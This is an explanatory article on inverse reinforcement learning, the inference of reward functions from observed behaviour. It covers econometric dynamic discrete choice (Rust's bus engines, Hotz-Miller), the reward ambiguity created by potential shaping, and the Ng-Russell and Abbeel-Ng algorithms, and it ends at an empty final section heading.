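# Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering reward functions from observed behavior

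## What inverse reinforcement learning asks

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person, animal or machine is trying to achieve from a record of its behavior. The answer is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the observed party prefers. The term also refers to the algorithms for solving this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible.

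Inverse reinforcement learning is useful in several fields. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) mentions labor economists who want to infer workers' preferences from their choices between job offers, and health economists who study physicians' treatment decisions to measure how they trade risk against benefit. Engineers record skilled drivers and pilots because they want a machine to do the same job. In all these cases, the log contains situations and choices but not the reward.

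"Demonstrator" is a safer term for the observed party than "expert", which papers often use, because a person can produce useful data without being very good at the task. A demonstration is one recorded sequence of states and actions.

### Rewards, policies and values

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choices. An MDP has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward function r(s,a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and dynamics P(s' | s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. For a driver crossing a city, the state might be the current intersection and the action a turn. The dynamics would include the chance of a closed road, and the reward might be minus the minutes spent on the next stretch. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything about the past that affects what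 happens next.

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away has weight γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of the same reward now. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when the process never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the expected total discounted reward from a state onward:

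V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The Q-function, Q^π(s,a), is the same total when the first action is a and later actions follow the policy. A state can have a low reward but a high value. For example, a slow side street earns a poor reward while the car is on it, but has a high value if it leads to the motorway.

For the best possible policy, the two functions satisfy a pair of equations named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

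Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] and V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a).

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. If the dynamics are known, a computer can start from any guess for V and apply these equations repeatedly to approach the true values. It then picks the action with the highest Q in each state. If the dynamics are unknown, a reinforcement learning algorithm has to try actions and improve its estimates from the results. Many IRL methods solve this forward problem again for each candidate reward they try.

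### The problem turned around

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, in *Learning agents for uncertain environments*. In his version, the task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behavior over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body.

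An observer who sees a driver on only one road, at one hour, learns almost nothing about what the driver would give up to avoid traffic. Sensory inputs matter because a driver who turns into a jam may not have seen it. The vehicle's capabilities matter too, because a detour that is a choice for a car may be the only route for a loaded truck that cannot climb the direct road.

Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations, given an MDP with its reward function removed. IRL methods differ mainly in how they define "best explains". The observer sometimes has the demonstrator's entire policy, an action for every state, but more often has only some recorded trajectories.

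In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell gave two motives for the problem. One is the scientific aim of finding out what reward a natural system is optimizing. A biologist who models a foraging bee with reinforcement learning has to decide what the bee maximizes. The reward may depend on flight time and the danger from predators as well as nectar, and IRL offers a way to estimate the weight of each instead of assuming it.

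The other motive is to build capable machines that learn a skill from someone who already has it. Driving is the standard example. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose it because a driver balances many aims at once and would struggle to write down the exact trade-off. Arora and Doshi illustrate the difficulty with a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car ahead near the junction, and −1 for one that does the opposite. This reward handles speed but ignores the gap to the car behind. The designer then has to add a term for the gap and balance the two, and so on for other aims, whereas recordings of real merges already reflect how drivers balance them.

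### Why not copy the behavior directly?

Behavioral cloning is a simpler way to make a machine drive like the demonstrator, and it often works well. It trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, as one would train any classifier, without inferring a reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, explain how it can fail, using a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing some example routes. The clone learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has no example to follow at one the demonstrator never visited. Small errors also build up, because one wrong turn takes the robot to a street that is rare in the data, where its next prediction is worse. A robot that has instead inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a sensible route through streets that no demonstration covers.

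The same goes for changes in the task. Suppose the driver's office moves. The cloned policy still contains turns toward the old office, but the penalties for a minute or a stop sign haven't changed, and a planner can combine them with the new destination. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, note that even a slight change in the dynamics, such as more randomness in where actions lead, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function carries over. If the new environment has extra states, the reward may only need to be extended to them.

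In planning tasks, the reward function is also often much more succinct than the optimal policy, according to course slides from McGill University (2024). In a city with ten thousand intersections, a policy needs an instruction for each one, but five numbers might be enough to describe the driver's preferences. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's stronger claim that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". This holds for the true reward, but it is harder to say whether it holds for a reward inferred from data, because many different reward functions can fit the same data.

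### Counting what a policy accumulates

To compare a candidate reward with observed behavior, one needs a summary of the behavior. Two summaries recur throughout the literature.

An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to 1. If a commuter spends the first step at home and every later step at work, and γ = 0.9, then home gets 0.1 and work gets 0.9. Expected reward is the sum of d^π(s,a) r(s,a) over all entries, divided by (1 − γ). So a policy is optimal for a reward exactly when no other achievable occupancy measure gives a larger sum. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines a demonstrator's shortfall as the gap between its sum and the largest achievable one.

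With thousands of states the full table is unwieldy, and a few recorded trips cannot fill it. Researchers therefore often assume that the reward depends on a short list of measured features φ(s,a), such as minutes, hills or collisions, through a weight for each:

r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … = w·φ(s,a).

The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of those features that it accumulates on average:

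μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ) ].

Since the weights are constant, they come out of the sum, and the value of the policy from its starting point is w·μ(π). An observer can estimate the demonstrator's μ without knowing w, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded demonstrations. If another policy has the same μ, it earns the same total reward as the demonstrator for every possible w, including the true one. However, the weights can only represent preferences about measured features. If the driver cares about scenery and nobody measured it, the estimate will instead put weight on whatever measured feature correlates with scenery.

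### From reward to noisy choice

Inferring a reward from behavior requires an assumption about how the reward produces the behavior, as AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) stresses. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q-value. But people sometimes take a slower road, and under this assumption a single such trip rules out every reward that makes that road even slightly worse.

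Softmax choice is the usual repair. It makes better actions exponentially more likely:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ).

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b, and τ is the noise scale. With two actions and τ = 1, a gap of 1 in Q gives the better action a probability of 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. The demonstrator becomes a perfect optimizer as τ shrinks toward zero, and the choices approach a coin flip as τ grows. Only the ratio of the gap to τ matters, so doubling both the rewards and τ leaves the behavior unchanged. In multi-step problems, the Q-values come from the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum in the recursion above with a smoothed maximum (a log-sum-exp).

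Kang derives the formula in two ways. In the econometrician's version, the demonstrator adds to each action's value a private random shock, which the observer cannot see, and takes the action with the highest sum. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. In the machine learning version there are no shocks. The demonstrator picks a set of probabilities q that maximizes expected value plus a bonus for randomness:

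Σₐ qₐQ(s,a) − τ Σₐ qₐ log qₐ.

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives log qₐ = Q(s,a)/τ + a constant, which is softmax again. Kang proves that the two models give the same policy once their scales match, so no one could tell from any record of states and actions which model is right.

Softmax models random errors that become less likely as the stakes rise. A driver who consistently overestimates how long hilly routes take is making a systematic error, and an observer who assumes softmax will mistake it for a dislike of hills.

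### Why behavior never fixes the reward

Even perfect data and a correct model of choice don't determine a unique reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total, so any behavior the demonstrator shows is optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Softmax choice rules out the all-zero reward when the demonstrator clearly favors some actions, since zero reward would imply equal probabilities. It does not remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, a change to the reward that Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell analyzed in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Potential shaping uses any function Φ that assigns each state a number, its potential, and replaces r(s,a) with r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). The demonstrator gains a bonus for entering a state with high potential and loses it on leaving. Along any path the added terms cancel in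 pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on any later choice. Every action's Q-value in a state s therefore falls by the same Φ(s), and the gaps between actions don't change. Both the optimal policy and the softmax policy stay the same, so the change in reward has no observable effect.

This is a problem for the claim that rewards transfer, because the cancellation depends on the dynamics used to compute the bonus. Suppose γ is close to 1 and an inferred reward adds 5 for the turn toward a bridge, then subtracts 5 when the car leaves the bridge. Nobody could detect this by watching ordinary traffic. If the bridge then closes and cars that make the turn end up back where they started, the reward still adds 5 for each turn but never subtracts it, so a machine planning with it may keep circling there.

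### A choice between two routes

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. A driver has two ways to get to work and makes ten trips.

| | Minutes | Hills | Reward | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 1 | −10 − h | 2 |
| Route B | 12 | 0 | −12 | 8 |

A minute costs the driver 1, and a hill costs h, which the observer does not know. What is h?

This is a very small MDP, with one decision between two actions, after which the trip ends. It involves no discounting or uncertain dynamics. The features are minutes and hills, their weights are −1 and −h, and the driver's observed averages are 11.6 minutes and 0.2 hills per trip. Fixing the weight on minutes at −1 rules out the all-zero reward and sets the unit, so h is the number of extra minutes of driving that would be as bad as one hill.

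The eight trips on B suggest that the driver will give up two minutes to avoid a hill, and the other two suggest that the driver won't. Those two may have been mistakes, or the driver may hardly care which route to take. We can't tell which from the ten records, and the value of h depends on the answer.

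## From 1964: inverse optimal control and the estimation of dynamic choice

Control theorists posed the inverse problem decades before anyone called it inverse reinforcement learning. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) looked for the criterion that would produce a given optimal policy under the system's constraints, and solved a few simple cases. A year later, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Rudolf Kalman solved the problem completely for one important class of systems.

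### Kalman's question

Kalman considered a system whose state x changes linearly, ẋ = Fx + Gu, where u is a single control input such as a thruster setting. He supposed that an engineer had already chosen a feedback law u = −Kx, with constant gains K, and asked for which quadratic costs, ∫(xᵀQx + u²)dt, this law is optimal. The matrix Q sets the penalty for straying from the target, and minus the cost serves as the reward.

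In a system with one state variable and dynamics ẋ = x + u, any deviation grows if there is no control. The law u = −kx changes the dynamics to ẋ = (1 − k)x, so any k above 1 brings the deviation back to zero. Solving the forward problem for the cost qx² + u², then expressing q in terms of k, gives q = k² − 2k. A gain of k = 3 is therefore optimal for q = 3. A gain of k = 1.5 also stabilizes the system, but it would need q = −0.75, which rewards deviation, so no sensible cost explains it. Kalman's general theorem says that a stabilizing law is optimal exactly when its "return difference" has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. This means that the feedback never makes the system more sensitive to disturbances than it would be without feedback.

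So a cost of this kind may not exist for a given behavior, and if one exists, it may not be unique. With two state variables, the control law has two gains but Q has three free entries, so many different costs can produce the same law. Control theorists are still working on the problem, for instance in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025).

Researchers later applied inverse optimal control to human movement, where the equations are nonlinear and there is no closed-form solution to invert. Katja Mombaur and colleagues (2010) studied walking, while Bastien Berret and colleagues (2011) studied arm movements and found evidence that people combine several costs when planning a reach. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both groups had to solve the full forward problem again for every candidate cost. Economists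 faced the same computational burden.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher chose for each bus whether to keep the engine and carry out routine maintenance or install a rebuilt one. An old engine costs more to run and is more likely to fail on the road, but a replacement cost about $8,000. Operations researchers usually start from such costs and derive the best replacement policy. Rust instead inferred the costs from Zurcher's decisions, which he called the "inverse" problem in a footnote.

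The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the last replacement, sorted into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. The reward is −c(x) for keeping an engine with mileage x and −RC, the replacement cost, for replacing it. Zurcher supplied ten years of records, and Rust fitted the model to 8,156 monthly observations of 104 buses.

If mileage were the whole state, the optimal policy would be to replace every engine above some threshold mileage. Zurcher's recorded replacements range from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles, so no threshold fits. Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things the odometer doesn't show, such as a failed component, a driver's report that the bus was running smoothly, or a workshop with no free bays. He rejected adding random errors to the choices as inconsistent, because the model would then treat Zurcher as an optimizer who also departs from the optimum at random.

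### From hidden shocks to the soft Bellman equation

This hidden information is the private shock behind softmax choice. Action a earns r(s,a) + ε(a), and since the agent doesn't yet know next month's shocks, the value of a state is an average over them:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] and V(s) = E[ maxₐ (Q(s,a) + ε(a)) ].

Writing Q this way requires what Rust called conditional independence: given the mileage, this month's shocks affect neither next month's mileage nor next month's shocks. Now let the shocks be independent draws from a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution with scale 1 and mean zero, so that Pr(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^−(x+c)), with c ≈ 0.577. The largest of the totals Q(s,a) + ε(a) is below x only if all of them are, so the probabilities multiply:

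Pr(max ≤ x) = exp( −e^−(x+c) · Σₐ exp Q(s,a) ).

This is the same Gumbel distribution, shifted to the right by log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). Since the unshifted distribution has mean zero, the shift is the mean, and V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). Substituting this into the equation for Q, and allowing a general noise scale τ, gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[ τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s',b)/τ) ].

The choice probabilities follow by differentiation. Raising Q(s,a) slightly raises the maximum by the same amount if the agent chooses a, and otherwise has no effect. The derivative of V(s) with respect to Q(s,a) is therefore the probability that the agent chooses a, and differentiating the log-sum-exp gives softmax. (The version without shocks, which gives a bonus for randomness instead, is known in machine learning as maximum causal entropy.)

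This model finally gives a number for h in the example of the driver with two routes. The Q-values are the rewards, −10 − h for route A and −12 for route B. The log odds of choosing B, log(8/2) ≈ 1.39, must equal the gap between the Q-values divided by τ, so h = 2 + 1.39τ. With τ = 1, a hill is as bad as about 3.4 minutes of driving, though with only ten trips the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, roughly 1.8 to 4.9 minutes. Under this model the two trips on A weren't mistakes, because the driver may have heard about roadworks on B. More trips on the same two roads would not reveal τ. To estimate it, the analyst needs to observe a different choice, for example between two flat routes that differ by a minute.

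### Three estimators

Rust's own method, the nested fixed point algorithm, is the most direct. The analyst guesses the reward parameters, solves the soft Bellman equation for them, computes the probability of every recorded choice, and adjusts the guess to make the recorded choices more likely. The equation must be solved again after each adjustment, and this solving is the inner loop. On an IBM PC, one solution with 90 mileage bins took about a minute. The problem grows quickly with more state variables, since three variables with 90 bins each make 729,000 cells.

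The estimates explained why Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average than on the 1975 buses, even though the newer buses' engines cost about 25 percent more. Monthly maintenance costs rose faster on the newer buses, by an estimated $3.75 for each additional 5,000 miles, compared with $1.70 on the 1975 buses. The model measures costs in units of the hidden shocks, so Rust used the company's actual replacement costs to convert them into dollars. When Rust asked Zurcher which replacement curve looked most like his own behavior, Zurcher picked the curves in which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8 percent after 350,000 miles, which came from the two cost functions that Rust also preferred.

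Some of the other conclusions are more fragile. Assuming that costs rise linearly with mileage, Rust could clearly reject, on the pooled data, the hypothesis that Zurcher ignored the future (γ = 0) in favor of γ = 0.9999. But when he let the cost function take any shape, the two discount factors fitted equally well, so the evidence for foresight depends on the assumed shape of the costs. Rust also rejected conditional independence for the newer buses, though not for the 1975 ones.

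Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller (1993) avoided the inner loop. To value an action, an analyst needs to know what the demonstrator will do afterwards, and can estimate this from the recorded choices. Their method first estimates the dynamics and the policy π(a | s), the latter from how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. It then calculates the average hidden shock when the demonstrator chooses a, which is −τ log π(a | s). For an action taken 1 percent of the time, the average shock is 4.6τ, because only a large shock could have made the action worthwhile.

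If the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s,a), the value of an action then splits into two parts:

Q(s,a) = w·R(s,a) + e(s,a).

R(s,a) contains the feature expectations of taking a now and following the estimated policy afterwards, and e(s,a) is the discounted total of the expected future shocks. Neither depends on w, so the analyst can solve linear equations for them once and then find w by ordinary logit regression. The drawback is noise from the first stage. In a state that appears three times in the data, the estimated probability of an action can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Kang notes that errors in the estimated dynamics also build up over the planning horizon.

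Nested pseudo-likelihood, from Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira (2002), fixes much of this by repetition. Like Hotz and Miller's method, it starts with an estimated policy and uses it to estimate the reward parameters. The analyst then computes a new softmax policy from those parameters, uses it to re-estimate them, and repeats both steps until the policy and parameters stop changing. If the process converges, it gives the same answer as the nested fixed point algorithm applied to the choice data, usually with fewer rounds of planning. Even before repetition, errors in the first policy have little effect on the estimates in large samples, because that policy is already close to optimal for the agent and small changes in policy near an optimum barely affect value.

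### Anchor actions

None of these estimators removes the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|·|A| rewards to find, but the choice probabilities give only |S|·(|A| − 1) independent numbers because they add up to 1 in each state. One remedy is to assume that the reward has a functional form with few parameters. Another is to choose an anchor action in each state and assume that its reward is known, often zero.

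Kang, following Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002), shows why this is enough. With τ = 1 and an anchor action a₀ whose reward is zero, the softmax formula and the soft Bellman equation combine into

V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s') | s, a₀].

Everything here except V is observable, so the analyst can solve for V, obtain the Q-values from the choice probabilities, and subtract the discounted future value to get the reward. In the bus study, Rust estimated the replacement cost, although Kang describes it as the known anchor. Rust's restrictions were that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that c(0) = 0.

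A model with the wrong anchor can fit observed choices exactly and still predict badly when circumstances change. Suppose the owner of a machine decides each month whether to run it or sell it. Running earns 1, selling earns 10 and ends the problem, γ is 0.9 and τ is 1. The owner runs the machine in about 83 percent of months. An analyst who wrongly assumes that selling earns 0 will infer that running also earns 0, and will reproduce the 83 percent exactly. Then the government announces that it will confiscate the machine at the end of the month. The owner now compares only the immediate rewards, 1 and 10, and has about one chance in 8,000 of running the machine. The analyst, who believes both rewards are 0, predicts a 50 percent chance.

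The simplest cautionary example is the reward r(s,a) = log π(a | s), which Rawat and Rust point out always fits perfectly. Under this reward every state has a soft value of log Σₐ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0, so the future never matters and the predicted policy is the same under any dynamics. In the example, it predicts that the owner will keep running the machine 83 percent of the time with or without confiscation, because the estimated immediate reward already includes all the effects of the owner's foresight.

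The choice of anchor doesn't affect predictions about a program that adds a known amount to some rewards and leaves the dynamics unchanged. The shaping terms still cancel, so every reward function that fits the old behavior implies the same response. Predicting behavior under new dynamics requires more information, such as a credible anchor or data from a second environment. Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that observing the same agent under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics identifies the reward up to a constant.

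### Two fields, one model

Rawat and Rust argue that econometrics and machine learning have converged on the same model for different purposes. Economists want counterfactual predictions, or forecasts of what people would do under untried conditions. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied too little to show what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Roboticists mostly want an agent that performs its task. They can tolerate an ambiguous reward as long as the robot stays in the conditions where the demonstrations were collected. But if a car learns in a city and then drives in the countryside,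 they face the same problem as economists, because the car must act under conditions absent from the data.

Field experiments can directly test counterfactual predictions. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) estimated a model of schooling and fertility using Mexican families in the control group of a randomized school-subsidy program. They used it to predict how families in the treatment group would respond to the subsidy, and Rawat and Rust judge the predictions accurate. This is good evidence that a structural model can forecast the effects of a policy that is absent from its data. However, this kind of forecast is easier because a subsidy mainly changes rewards and leaves the dynamics of schooling largely unchanged.

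Researchers now borrow methods across the fields as well. In *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (2019; journal version 2025), Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt brought a reinforcement learning technique to Hotz and Miller's estimator. They approximate R(s,a) with a weighted sum of simple functions, choosing the weights so that R(s,a) agrees on average with φ(s,a) + γR(s',a') over the recorded transitions. They therefore don't need a model of the dynamics, though maximum likelihood is still more precise if the analyst knows the correct form of the dynamics. Kang adds that a version following only the anchor action can diverge, because the demonstrator visits states in different proportions from someone who always takes that action. Kang's estimator, GLADIUS, also avoids modeling the dynamics.

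Borrowing in the other direction, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, applied adversarial IRL, a neural network method, to 15 months of data from a serialized fiction platform. After each episode, readers could pay for the next one, wait for free access or leave. The state includes the text of the chapters, and nobody could write down a reader's beliefs about how the next chapter depends on the current one. Adversarial IRL is a natural choice here because it needs no explicit dynamics. To anchor the rewards, the paper uses an assumption from economics that leaving has zero reward and ends the decision problem.

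Lee and colleagues found that two main groups of readers, those who pay and those who wait, do most of the reading and make nearly all the purchases. In their simulations, free access could increase a reader's later purchases by helping the reader get past weaker episodes, and placing the paywalls at the most engaging episodes was profitable. Setting the reward for leaving to zero is convenient, but readers who quit presumably do something else with the evening. If that is worth more than zero, the estimated reward for reading has the same kind of error as in the machine example. The error would have little effect on a forecast about prices, but it could matter in one about a series that ends early.

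## 1998 to 2009: optimality constraints, feature matching and maximum margin

Economists attributed a demonstrator's inconsistent choices to hidden shocks. The machine learning researchers who first took up Russell's 1998 question left out the shocks and assumed that the demonstrator always takes a best action. They therefore had no choice probabilities to fit and knew only that the observed behavior earns at least as much reward as any alternative. Many reward functions satisfy this condition, and much of the next decade's work dealt with this ambiguity.

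### The conditions for an optimal policy

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with the easiest case, in which the number of states is finite, the dynamics and the demonstrator's whole policy π are known, and the reward R(s) depends only on the state. R is then a list of numbers, one per state. Row s of the matrix P_π contains the probabilities of the next states when the demonstrator acts in s, and row s of the matrix P_a contains the probabilities for action a.

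Cevher (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short derivation. The value of each state under π is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no other first action has a higher Q-value in any state. Both Q-values contain the same R(s), which cancels, and what remains is P_πV ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives

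(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The demonstrator's action must lead to states that are worth, on average, at least as much as those reached by any other action. Everything except R is known, so this condition is a set of linear inequalities in R, one for each state and alternative action. If they all hold strictly, π is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a cat can sit in the kitchen or at the window, and each hour it can stay or switch. It always goes to the window and stays there. The difference in value between the two places is R(window) − R(kitchen), so the inequalities only require R(window) ≥ R(kitchen). Equal rewards satisfy this condition, including a reward of zero for both places.

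### Choosing one reward with a linear program

To pick one reward from the many, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which a single departure from the policy is expensive, and among those they preferred small ones. Both Cevher and Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a student survey, set out the resulting problem:

maximize Σₛ minₐ [ (P_π(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

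subject to the inequalities above and |R(s)| ≤ R_max. Here P_π(s) is row s of the matrix, and the minimum runs over the actions the demonstrator did not choose. The bracket is therefore the gap to the next-best action. Without the bound R_max the problem would have no solution, because doubling R doubles every gap. The penalty λ favors rewards that are zero in most states.

For the cat, the objective is 2(R(window) − R(kitchen)) − λ(|R(window)| + |R(kitchen)|). With R_max = 1, any λ below 2 gives the window a reward of +1 and the kitchen −1, and any λ above 2 gives both a reward of zero. Fischer describes this kind of threshold for the general case, along with the advice to set λ just below it to get the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. The cat's behavior thus determines only the order of the rewards, while their size depends on the analyst's choice of λ and R_max.

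A continuous state space gives infinitely many inequalities, so the second version of the method checks a finite sample of states and writes the reward as a weighted sum of features. There may be no such sum, other than zero, that makes the policy optimal. The method therefore allows violations of the inequalities but counts them double in the objective, a factor Ng and Russell chose by trial.

A third version needs only recorded trajectories, from which it estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations. The algorithm starts with a random policy and looks for weights, each between −1 and 1, under which the demonstrator outperforms that policy by as much as possible. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies, and chooses new weights by comparing the demonstrator with the whole list. This continues until the analyst is satisfied with the reward.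 Each round requires solving a full planning problem, as did the inner loop that slowed Rust's bus study. Course slides from Brown University (2024) call this version "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

Ng and Russell tested their methods on toy problems. In a small grid world with one rewarding corner, the linear program with a suitable penalty recovered a reward close to the true one. In mountain car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the inferred reward correctly separated the goal from the rest of the valley. The demonstrators acted optimally for rewards that the experimenters had written, so the tests show little about how well the methods work on human data.

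In the example of the driver with two routes, if the policy is to take route B, the usual choice, the only inequality is −12 ≥ −10 − h, so h ≥ 2. The gap to the next-best action is h − 2, and maximizing it sets h to the analyst's upper bound, whether that is 10 or 50. Adding a penalty of λh doesn't change this result if λ is below 1, but gives h = 2 if λ is above 1. The policy also doesn't account for the two trips on route A. An optimal driver who uses both routes must be indifferent between them, which would make h exactly 2.

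### Matching the demonstrator without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng avoided the choice in 2004 by aiming for a good policy instead of the right reward. Suppose the true reward is w*·φ(s), where the features lie between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Let μ_E be the demonstrator's feature expectations. If a policy π comes within a distance ε of them, then

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

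The first inequality holds because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the second because w* has length at most 1. So a near match in feature expectations guarantees nearly equal reward, whatever w* is. If the features omit part of what the demonstrator cares about, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the omitted part.

To find such a policy, the max-margin algorithm builds on Ng and Russell's third version:

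1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for the reward w·φ, add its feature expectations to the list, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the problem a support vector machine solves when it separates two classes of points, here with the demonstrator alone in one class. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes w as a classifier that can tell the demonstrator from every earlier imitation, while step 4 looks for an imitation that w would classify as the demonstrator. Adversarial methods later used the same idea with neural networks.

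The algorithm returns a list of policies, and a person can inspect them and pick one. Alternatively, the machine can mix them. It computes the proportions that bring the average feature expectations closest to μ_E, draws one policy at the start of each run with those probabilities, and follows it to the end. With k features, a mixture of k + 1 policies is enough.

Abbeel and Ng also gave a projection algorithm that does not need the support vector machine. It tracks a point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and uses the difference μ_E − μ̄ as the weights. It then computes the best policy for those weights and moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line from μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations. In their grid-world tests, the projection algorithm converged slightly faster.

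Both algorithms stop after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ),

and to succeed with probability 1 − δ they need no more than

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The number of states appears in neither formula, which is the main attraction. The second is very cautious, though. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and an allowed loss of 1 out of a possible total of 10, it asks for about 19,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment used one for each style.

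One experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 regions, a few of which held rewards. Moves failed 30 percent of the time. A few demonstrations were enough to approach the demonstrator's performance. A program that repeated the demonstrator's actions in familiar states and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. Two other programs learned one rule for each region and never performed as well, however much data they had, because a good policy has to vary within a region.

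### Five ways to drive

In the driving simulator, the learner travelled along a highway at a fixed 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic. It could only choose among three lanes and the grass on either side. Five features recorded its position across the road, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One author demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" style that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the authors picked a policy by inspection.

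The learned policies drove similarly to the demonstrators. The nice demonstrator never collided and scored 0.598 for the right lane, and the learned policy scored 0.0001 for collisions and 0.604 for the right lane. For the nasty style, the demonstrator scored 0.117 for collisions and the learned policy scored 0.133. The inferred weight on collisions was negative for the nice style and strongly positive for the nasty one.

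Abbeel and Ng gave no guarantee about the weights, and the fifth driving style shows why. The demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and hit whatever was in it. The chosen policy did the same, with a weight of 0.81 on the middle lane. But the right lane got −0.51 and the grass beside it only −0.015, though the demonstrator had used neither. A car that followed these weights would drive onto the grass if the middle lane closed. Although the policy copies the demonstrator well on this highway, the reward that produced it is a poor basis for driving anywhere else.

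The same thing happens with the two routes. The driver averages 11.6 minutes and 0.2 hills. If the projection algorithm starts with a policy that always takes route A, at 10 minutes and 1 hill, its weights are the driver's averages minus that policy's, or +1.6 on minutes and −0.8 on hills. Route B is best for those weights. The line from A to B passes through the driver's averages at a mixture of 80 percent B and 20 percent A, so the algorithm stops. This mixture has the same expected reward as the driver for every h, so h remains undetermined. The weights don't identify h either, since +1.6 on minutes would mean that the driver enjoys long trips. Starting from route B would reverse both signs.

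### Doing better than the demonstrator

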